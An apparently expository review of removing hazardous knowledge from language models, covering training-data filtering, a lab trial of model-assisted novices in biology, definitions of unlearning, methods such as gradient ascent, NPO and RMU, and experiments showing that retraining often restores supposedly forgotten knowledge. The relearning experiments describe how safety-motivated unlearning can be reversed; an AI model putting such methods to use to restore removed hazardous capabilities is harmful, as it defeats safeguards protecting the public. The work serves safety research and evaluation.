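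### How well the premises hold

The tiger in the example is only a big striped cat, so the first premise is true by definition. Real tigers have properties that don't follow from being big, striped or cats, such as the length of a tigress's pregnancy. People had to learn that by observation, and a model that has never read the figure can only guess roughly from other animals. If an ability depends on details like this, and few documents contain them, deleting those documents could remove the ability. Bogen and colleagues accept that some data is harmful in itself, such as intimate images shared without consent, and that developers can sometimes remove it. It is hard to establish publicly how much of the hazardous knowledge in biology consists of rare details, because a list of them would itself be hazardous.

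Whether a useful model must keep the component facts depends on the facts and on the users. The case for keeping them is strongest for basic science, which many other subjects depend on, and for computer security, where defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge. It is much weaker for specialist methods that only a few hundred laboratories use. A model that answers questions from a bank's customers does not need virology, and a developer could offer virologists a separate model.

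The third premise, that a capable model can combine the facts, is a matter of degree. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time, while a model with 99% reliability per step completes it 82% of the time. Success rates on real tasks can be higher because people can notice a mistake and try again, but a modest improvement in a model can still turn a collection of facts into a working ability. A removal that was effective for one generation of models may therefore fail for the next, even if the developer removes the same text. The experiments by Treutlein and colleagues probably understate what models can do, because the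 models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and a model that can reason at length before answering has a better chance of combining the facts.

There is also direct evidence against the strongest form of this conclusion, that models can easily rebuild whatever a developer leaves out. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data but kept biology, and their largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Small models like these are presumably the worst at combining facts, though the effect of filtering grew with model size over the range tested. The filter also removed medicine as a whole, including harmless facts. These models therefore could not reconstruct medicine from biology, but the experiment did not test whether a much larger model could reconstruct one narrow topic from the rest of medicine.

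A model may be able to work out hazardous information by combining facts from other documents, so deleting the text that states it doesn't guarantee that the ability is gone. Deletion still helps, because a model that has to work out an answer will fail more often than one that has read it.

### What novices could do with a model's help

Even if a model can work out how to make something, a person with equipment still has to make it. Bogen and colleagues point out that whether a user can produce a toxic molecule depends partly on what they already know. Someone who has a recipe but is stuck on one reaction might need only an innocuous explanation of it, while even complete and correct instructions may not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

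Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. A randomly assigned group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. Participants worked alone, with no instruction beyond safety training and an introduction to using language models, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

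The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a type of virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

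Other measures slightly favored the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate hindrance and a substantial benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

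Gaps in the models' knowledge were only one of the things holding people back. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. The novices may also have been unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These models were chosen for their high scores on biology benchmarks, so a high score did not mean a model could reliably apply its knowledge to a particular job.

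Hands-on skill was less of an obstacle for some tasks than experts had assumed. More than half of the group without language models taught themselves to grow cells, which is supposed to require know-how learned from a mentor.

The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. Most importantly, it tested models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

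The trial also did not test removal. It compared people using models that still had whatever hazardous knowledge they had learned in training with people who could search the web. To measure how much deletion would hinder a novice, a trial would have to give one group an ordinary model and the other the same model without that knowledge.

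## What counts as removal, and how unlearning methods work

Researchers have used the name "unlearning" for three different goals. One is to get the model that training would have produced without certain documents. Another is to make a model lose a subject altogether, and the third is to stop it from stating what it knows. Two papers from 2026 argue that using one name for all three is harmful because it leads people to judge a method built for one goal by tests designed for another.

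### A model that never saw the documents

The oldest meaning of removal comes from privacy law, and its ideal result is a model trained only on the retain set. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) traces this ideal to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and says an unlearning method should get the same result faster than retraining would.

Training involves chance, so "the same result" needs a definition. The initial weights are random and developers shuffle the texts, which means that two runs on identical data end with slightly different weights. The standard therefore compares probabilities. Let $U$ be the model after unlearning and $R$ a model retrained without the forget set. For every set $S$ of possible weights,

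$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. Unlearning is exact if both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero, in which case nobody could tell the two procedures apart by their results. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. In the exact definition given by *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the condition covers every dataset and every record in it, so a method can't qualify by handling typical records well. Xu and colleagues add that agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough either.

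Retraining meets the standard by definition, but it takes a great deal of computation. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. To remove a single 1,000-token page from one of them, a developer would have to process practically all of that text again, and repeat this for the next request. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note in *Position* that the original training setup, or detailed records of where the data came from, may also be unavailable. Checking a less demanding method against the standard also takes a lot of computation, because one retrained model is only a single draw from the distribution.

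The comparison takes little compute when researchers add the knowledge by fine-tuning. TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, consists of profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. No model has learned about these people in pretraining. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 200, tries to make it forget some of them, and compares the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. However, this tests the removal of knowledge that a model learned recently and from one source.

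Even a method that met the standard perfectly would not protect everyone. *Protecting the Undeleted* proves that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct nearly all the training data whenever the unlearning method satisfies a definition that perfect retraining also satisfies.

### One document to forget and a thousand to keep

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call the removal of particular documents' influence "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a concept or behavior, where the forget set is only a sample and the method has to generalize from it. An unlearned model should then be compared with a model trained without any document that contains the knowledge, including those the developer never found. Yoon and colleagues want a similar separation, but they reserve "machine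 unlearning" for the removal of specified documents and use other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal, for methods that change what a model says or can do.

Suppose 1,001 documents in a training set mention that the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland in 1472. One is a newspaper article whose publisher wants it deleted, and the other thousand will stay in the set.

If a model were retrained without the article, the year would still appear a thousand times in its training data, so it would answer 1472. A model that has unlearned the article should give the same answer. Feldman's definition of memorization compares training with and without an example, and by that definition the article contributes almost nothing to the answer. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the correct procedure in such cases is to leave the model as it is, so a method that erased the year would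 have failed.

If the aim is to remove the fact, the right comparison is with a model trained on none of the 1,001 documents, and the method fails if the year remains in the model. A developer who supplies only the newspaper article relies on the method to generalize. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when researchers had identified only some of the corrupted data.

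If the only requirement is that the model not state the year, it can refuse to answer, which differs from both other outcomes. A model that had never read the year would probably guess one, as Yoon and colleagues observe of retrained models in general. Refusing still earns a perfect score on any unlearning test that only checks whether the model gives the right year.

The distinction disappears when one document is the only source, as it might be for mq7482@company. But the same fact often appears in both the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, used a program to extract facts from the forget and retain sets of MUSE, an unlearning benchmark built from news articles and books. The news forget set contained 24,763 facts, of which 31.7% were also in the retain set. For books, the share was 33.7%. Counting these shared facts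 as failures raised one measure of leftover knowledge from 19.7% to 26.1%. The shares are approximate because the program found only exact matches, and the same words can mean different things in different contexts. The Orkney question comes from the paper's example of such a test, in which a model still answers 1472 after unlearning. Whether that is a failure depends on where else the year appears and on what the developer was asked to remove.

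Untraining can also remove more than a developer wants. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained its model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission. If a model retrained without those solutions would be worse at mathematics in general, the untrained model must be worse too. A method that blocks the copied solutions while keeping the skill may be useful, but it leaves the data's influence in the model.

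With hazardous material, the aim is for the model to lose its knowledge of the subject. The definition is hardest to apply to this aim because the forget set can only be a sample of the relevant text. Triantafillou and colleagues add that some abilities have no natural set of source documents, and that their definition does not cover these abilities.

### Gradient ascent

Most unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues write the general loss as

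$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\,\Omega(\theta, \theta_0)$$

where $\theta$ is the current weights and $\theta_0$ the original ones. The first term falls as the model loses the target, the second falls as it predicts the retain set better, and $\Omega$ is an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. The $\lambda$s and $\gamma$ set the balance. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

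Gradient ascent uses the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where the tokens $x_i$ come from the forget set. Training lowered the penalty on this text, so raising it should roughly undo the training. The loss rewards the model for giving each token of the forget text a lower probability. Any weight can change, as in normal fine-tuning.

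This loss has no minimum, so training can always push it lower. Cutting a token's probability from one in a hundred to one in a million lowers its term from −4.6 to −13.8. As in ordinary training, the push is weakest on tokens the model predicts confidently, so in unlearning it grows as the model forgets. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they tried to make a model forget 1% of the TOFU authors, it came closest to the retrained model at the sixth update and then deteriorated rapidly, even with a retain term. Models in this state tend to repeat words or write gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the right moment varies without a clear pattern.

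Weighted gradient ascent reduces the push on tokens that are already gone. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, give its loss as the retain loss minus a multiple of the forget loss, with each forget token's contribution scaled by

$$[p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})]^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, a token that the model predicts with 90% probability has a weight of 0.9, and one at 1% has a weight of 0.01. The method therefore acts first on the tokens the model predicts with the highest probability.

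### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues built a similar brake into the loss itself. They started from preference optimization, which fine-tunes a chat model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one they rejected. Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the rejected answers, and the forget set supplies them. For a question $x$ with an answer $y$ to be forgotten, the loss is

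$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

averaged over the forget set. It rewards the model for making the answer less likely than the original model did. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, it can't fall below zero. Each update has the same direction as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

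This weight is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.18 when the answer has become ten times less likely, and to 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 throughout training and NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple classifier's parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

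On TOFU, an unlearned model passed if a statistical test found no significant difference between its answers and those of the retrained model. The test used at most 300 questions, so passing does not show that the two models are the same. When 10% of the authors had to be forgotten, only NPO with a retain term passed while keeping most of the model's other abilities. The resulting model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, much as a model that had never read about them would.

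Neither gradient ascent nor NPO specifies where the lost probability should go. Triantafillou and colleagues cite later work that found it moving to paraphrases. If the forget text is "Orkney became part of Scotland in 1472", the loss penalizes only those words in that order. It doesn't directly penalize "Scotland annexed the islands in 1472", so a model can satisfy it and still express the same fact.

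### Misdirecting the model's representations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, targets the model's internal processing rather than its output. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use and add to. RMU scrambles the hidden states at one fairly early layer, but only for text like the forget set.

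Its forget loss, for a passage of $n$ tokens, is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at the chosen layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction fixed at the start, and $c$ sets how far along it the states should go. The retain loss has the same form, but its target is the hidden state that the original model would have produced:

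$$L_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\theta_0}(t)\rVert^2$$

The total loss is $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant unrelated to the exponent in weighted gradient ascent. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose layer 7 of the model's 32, with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. They updated only the feed-forward weights in that layer and the two before it. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, and many researchers think models store facts there.

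Suppose a developer uses these settings with a forget set of articles on Scottish history. Before unlearning, the model receives the text "The Orkney Islands became part of Scotland in". The early layers identify "Orkney Islands" as a place and "became part of" as a change of ownership, later layers add the date, and the final hidden state gives 1472 a high probability.

During RMU, the model processes one of the history articles. At layer 7, the forget loss pulls the hidden states of "Orkney", "Scotland" and even "in" toward the same meaningless point. The model also processes an unrelated Wikipedia passage, such as one on bicycle gears, and the retain loss keeps its hidden states where they were. The weights in layers 5 to 7 change slightly to reduce both losses, and the procedure repeats for a few hundred batches.

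Afterwards, the same sentence about Orkney produces nearly identical, meaningless states at layer 8. The later layers have not changed, but they were never trained on states like these, so the prediction fails. The states for a sentence about bicycle gears barely change. If the retain set had included Scottish history, the two losses would have pushed the same states toward different targets, which helps explain why Li and colleagues got better results when the forget and retain sets were dissimilar.

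The RMU procedure never refers to the year 1472. It leaves the weights in the other 29 layers unchanged, including any that supplied the date. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it. An earlier version steered the model's states toward those of a novice in the subject, but they found that the benefit came from making the states larger and that the direction hardly mattered, so they switched to a random direction.

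### Pushing the weights away from their old values

The general loss can include a penalty for moving away from the original weights. Weight-divergence regularization, a method by Siddiqui and colleagues, turns that penalty into a reward:

$$L_{\text{WDR}} = L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\theta_j - \theta_{0,j})^2}$$

The square root is the typical distance the model's $m$ weights have moved. It includes every weight, and moving them in any direction that doesn't hurt predictions on the retain set lowers the loss.

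The forget set does not appear in this loss. The loss protects only the knowledge that the model uses on the retain set, and other knowledge can change. The method is therefore likely to disturb the target knowledge, along with any harmless knowledge that the developer forgot to include in the retain set.

Since developers cannot tell from the loss when the target is gone, they need another way to decide when to stop. Wybitul and colleagues applied this method, RMU and weighted gradient ascent to small models trained on Wikipedia. They stopped each run when the model predicted biology text slightly worse than a model trained without the biology articles, reasoning that any further decline would reflect damage to the model rather than removal of biology. This rule uses a retrained model as the reference, which was practical because their models had only 254 million parameters.

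### Editing a single fact

Model editing changes one association directly. A typical edit changes a model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is from Paris to Rome, even when the question is reworded. For unlearning, the new answer can be empty.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, treat the last weight matrix in a feed-forward block, $W$, as a lookup table. It takes in a vector called a key, which represents something like "Orkney Islands", and puts out a value that carries information about it. They look for a new matrix $\tilde{W}$ that minimizes

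$$\lVert \tilde{W}K_f - M_n \rVert^2 + \lVert M_f^{\top}\tilde{W}K_f \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde{W}K_0 - M_0 \rVert^2$$

$K_f$ holds the keys of the facts to forget, and $M_f$ holds their old values. The first term rewards a neutral output $M_n$, such as the representation of the marker that ends a text. The second rewards an output with nothing in common with the old value. The third preserves a sample of 100,000 other entries, with keys $K_0$ and values $M_0$. With a small added term to keep the matrix close to the original, a formula gives the solution for each edited layer in one step, without fine-tuning.

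The solution prevents the layer from producing any output along the old values' directions, whatever the input. Forgetting one fact removes one of the layer's thousands of dimensions, which is tolerable, but forgetting a long list of facts would remove many more. Lin and colleagues switch to a gradient-based version for larger sets of facts.

An edit like this controls which weights change more precisely than which knowledge changes. The method computes the key at the last token of "Orkney Islands", before the model processes what is being asked about them, so the edit may also disturb what the layer supplies about Orkney's cathedral or ferries. The question "Which islands did Scotland gain in 1472?" starts from a different key, which the edit does not target. Other layers may also hold the year.

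### Near-chance scores as evidence of success

Li and colleagues judged RMU by multiple-choice tests. They wanted low scores on the WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%, and unchanged scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Their results for three open-weight models, in percent before and after unlearning, were:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
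| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The slightly different biology scores given earlier for Zephyr-7B come from a previous release of the paper. Three older methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. One based on gradient ascent lowered the biology score only to 59.5%, but it also reduced the MMLU score to 44.7% and left the model barely able to hold a conversation. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage. Zephyr-7B's chemistry score stayed at 45.8% after RMU, so the model had not simply lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

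Li and colleagues also tested whether the models retained knowledge that their answers did not reveal. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct choice from the models' hidden states, and these did only slightly better than chance. The automated search for adversarial text had worked on the original Yi-34B, but it got only gibberish from the unlearned model, even after 2,500 steps. They concluded that RMU did more than superficially hide the information.

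These results show that RMU changed the models' behavior far more selectively than earlier methods did. But none of the comparisons involved a model trained without the hazardous material, so they cannot show that RMU produced anything like one. Yoon and colleagues therefore classify WMDP as a test of suppressed ability. The small fall in MMLU is also an average over many subjects, and Zephyr-7B's score on ordinary virology dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest of its three levels of removal, where the model stops giving the information under standard prompts but its weights may still hold it. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the computer-security forget set and its score on those questions recovered.

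## Telling suppressed knowledge from deleted knowledge

The unlearned model that regained its computer-security score may have kept the knowledge all along or relearned it from the text that Li and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Knowledge is suppressed if the weights still hold it but the model no longer shows it, and deleted if the weights no longer hold it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because users who fine-tune them might accidentally restore suppressed knowledge.

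### Why a wrong answer proves little

A model may give wrong answers about a fact because it has lost the fact or because it still has it but no longer uses it. RMU, for example, leaves most of a network's layers unchanged, so the fact may still be stored in them. A model may also fail on one form of a question and succeed on another. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), which extends the TOFU benchmark to five languages, reports that facts unlearned in one language are forgotten very unevenly in the others. Forgetting carries over best between languages that share a script and family.

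A model may still hold knowledge even when its outputs match those of a model that never had it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions on both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only model. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the knowledge to remove was multiplication and division.

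Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, with random starting weights, to imitate the English-only model's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Before the Korean training, the two imitators behaved alike and differed only in their starting weights, so the faster one's advantage must have come from something left in its old weights.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

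Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of deletion. They use the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should be no different, apart from the chance variation in any training run. In symbols,

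$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the weights after the original training, and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that someone could learn about the answer by examining the weights. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

Nobody can go back and train the same model on different data, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. It uses a set of independent facts, where knowing some does not help anyone guess the rest. The developer has the model unlearn all of them. The tester then fine-tunes the model on some of the facts and asks about the others.

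Suppose a developer has made a model forget the years of a hundred events. A tester retrains it on eighty of them, including the release of the arcade game Pac-Man in 1980, and then asks about the other twenty, including when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. The model can't work out that year from the date of Pac-Man. If it now answers 1975 and gets most of the other held-out years right, those years were still in its weights, and the retraining only got the model to use them again.

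In earlier relearning tests, researchers fine-tuned a model on the forgotten material itself and measured how quickly its score recovered. The results were hard to interpret because there was no standard for how quick a recovery had to be to indicate suppressed knowledge, and a long enough run would teach the material from scratch. If the retraining facts are independent of the test facts, the tester can retrain for longer without teaching the model the answers.

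If the held-out facts return, they were suppressed, but they may still be in the model even if they don't return. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so restoring eighty of them would not restore the other twenty. The test also doesn't work for an ability such as programming, because the parts of the ability are not independent.

### What came back

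Deeb and Roger mainly tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on four datasets. The first contained twentieth-century events and their years. The second contained MMLU questions, grouped so that the retraining and test questions came from different subjects. The third was a version of WMDP with near-duplicates removed, which left 785 questions. The model had learned the facts in these three datasets during pretraining. The fourth paired random names with random birth years, and the researchers first had to teach the model these pairs by fine-tuning.

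They divided each dataset into five groups of 157 facts, retrained on four groups and tested on the fifth. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but tested them as four-choice questions, so that a model could not pass just by losing the ability to handle one format. The three unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and fine-tuning on wrong answers. For the main results, they chose a strength for each method that reduced accuracy on the knowledge to be kept by no more than 5%.

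They measured the outcome as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so any general benefit from practice with the questions appears in both numbers.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method on the three datasets of pretrained facts. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the knowledge to be kept had fallen to 25%, but retraining still restored a high score on the unlearned years.

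The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, that rate would mean a score of 52.8%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model would have recovered about 79% of its margin over chance.

Deeb and Roger also retrained the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. Li and colleagues had used classifiers to look for the answers in their models' hidden states and found almost no trace of them. But hidden states show only what a network computes in response to a prompt, and the weights can hold knowledge that the network is not using.

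### Whether retraining teaches the facts anew

Deeb and Roger used the invented birthdays to check directly whether the retraining taught the model the held-out facts, or at least taught it to guess them. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The best score they could get was 31.2%, against 25% for random guessing.

They could not do the same for real events, because every copy of Llama 3 has read about the twentieth century. For those events, the argument depends on how well they chose the facts. The wrong answer choices in the question about Juan Carlos were 1971, 1973 and 1978, so a rough sense of the period would not have helped the model much.

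*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) compared image classifiers that had unlearned certain training images with a classifier trained from scratch without those images. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the images to about 50%. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of classifier only on images that were meant to be kept. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned classifiers but stayed at 50% in the one trained from scratch. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten images, so it could not have taught them to either kind of classifier.

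Deletion may also leave a gap that new training fills unusually easily. This may explain part of the Korean result, since fast relearning could reflect little more than leftover grammar or vocabulary. It cannot explain why an arbitrary date returned when the retraining never mentioned it. If only 1975 would fill the gap, and not 1973, then the gap contains information about the date, and by Deeb and Roger's definition the weights still hold that information.

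### The corrected birthdays

In the first version of the study, the model recovered the invented birthdays after retraining, as it had the pretrained facts. After an ICLR reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that they had unintentionally given some names more than one birthday. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment. The recovery rate was now below 35% for gradient ascent with a retain term and for training on wrong answers, but it remained high for RMU. If the model had known nearly all the birthdays beforehand, 35% is close to the score of the model that had never seen them. The two methods with low recovery rates are fairly simple, yet they seem to have deleted the facts, or at least made them unrecoverable by this test.

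Another of their experiments suggests that the test can detect hidden birthdays. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was right 98% of the time. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays but was still 82% on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%.

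Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model that are easy to reverse. The model had also learned the invented birthdays last, from short sentences of similar form. The year of a real event may have appeared in hundreds of documents, in many different contexts, so unlearning it from a few sentences might affect only some of the ways the model can recall it. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) likewise argue in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* that how a model first learned something affects how well it can unlearn it.

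A less convincing explanation is that random birthdays are unrelated, so restoring some would not help restore the rest. The exact years of unrelated events are nearly as arbitrary, yet they came back, as did the birthdays hidden in the first half of the layers. Scattering invented birthdays through a pretraining dataset would help show whether it matters more that the facts were invented or that the model learned them late.

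The correction casts doubt on TOFU and other benchmarks built on facts taught by fine-tuning. These benchmarks may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous knowledge, which models learn in pretraining. But the evidence comes from a single dataset, and in other experiments TOFU facts have returned after unlearning.

### Related text and similar sentences

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether loosely related text could restore forgotten material. They used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned it on part of the forgotten text, leaving out every passage that named a particular book. One question gave the title of another book by the same author and asked for the omitted one. The original model answered "Le Petit Sultan" and the unlearned model "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning,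 the model answered "Le Petit Sultan" again, although the fine-tuning text mentioned only the other book and nobody could have deduced one title from the other.

They did the same with a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily". After the researchers fine-tuned it on excerpts that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger". In both experiments, the missing names returned more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been brief. Longer unlearning made them harder to recover.

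Retraining a model on text about Harry Potter seems likely to revive its knowledge of Harry Potter. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, with retraining texts at three levels of relevance to the forgotten subject, the lowest being meaningless Latin filler. More relevant text appeared to bring back more of the forgotten knowledge.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute this. They found that the three sets of text differed in size, so some models had received more updates than others. Recovery also rose and fell during retraining, so measuring it at a single point could favor one set by chance. When they gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best score, relevant text lost most of its advantage. On the Harry Potter questions, the Latin filler worked about as well as text about Harry.

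They argue that similar sentence structure matters more than similar topic. They tested this on TOFU, where the forgotten questions asked for an author's full name, given a place and date of birth. One retraining set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for different authors' full names in the same wording as the forgotten questions. The second set consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, it restored names after a few updates while the first set recovered nothing, even though only the first set contained the forgotten names.

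Yoon, Hong and colleagues attribute the effect to the stock phrases in the answers to be forgotten. In "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", the stock phrase is everything before the name. This phrase recurs in every answer to be forgotten, and unlearning raised the loss on it more than on the names. Training the model on the same phrase about other people restored the phrase, and the model then produced the forgotten names again.

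Their remedy is to paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, so that no single phrase can absorb most of the change. With enough unlearning, the names then stayed forgotten even after retraining on the similarly worded questions. Paraphrasing also did less harm, raising the average score on the authors the model was supposed to remember, from 0.16 to 0.31. The remedy may help less with ordinary text, because TOFU is unusually repetitive. In BLUR, the retraining sets differ only slightly in how similar they are to the forgotten questions.

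Deeb and Roger's retraining questions shared a format with their test questions, so some of the recovery they saw may also have come from the model relearning that format. This does not weaken their conclusion, because practice with a format can bring back the right year only if the year was still in the weights.

### Why unlearning tends to suppress

An unlearning loss falls when the model stops giving certain outputs, whether or not the knowledge behind them is deleted, and fine-tuning tends to find a small change to the weights that lowers it. Suppose a model has to stop giving the years of 500 events. Deleting the years would take many separate changes, each helping with one event or a few. Changing how the model responds to questions about dates helps with all 500 at once, so every example pushes the weights toward that change. Retraining on 400 of the events then reverses the shared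 change, and the model gives the other 100 years again too.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a similar pattern inside Llama 3.1. Its internal representations of the forgotten text varied mostly along a few directions, which many different passages shared. Unlearning moved the representations mainly along those directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the movement there. Less of it came back along the minor directions. A simplified mathematical model gives the share of the movement that retraining reverses along direction $k$ as roughly

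$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the amount of retraining and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the movement along a major direction, it has reversed only about 4.5% along one with a hundredth of the variance.

A collapse in a model's performance can also be reversible. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied 100 successive unlearning requests to the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. A moderate version of gradient ascent lowered its accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to 9.1%, and a more aggressive version lowered it to zero. Both models appeared to have collapsed, but after brief retraining on the forgotten text, the first returned to 80.0%, while the second reached only 2.1%.

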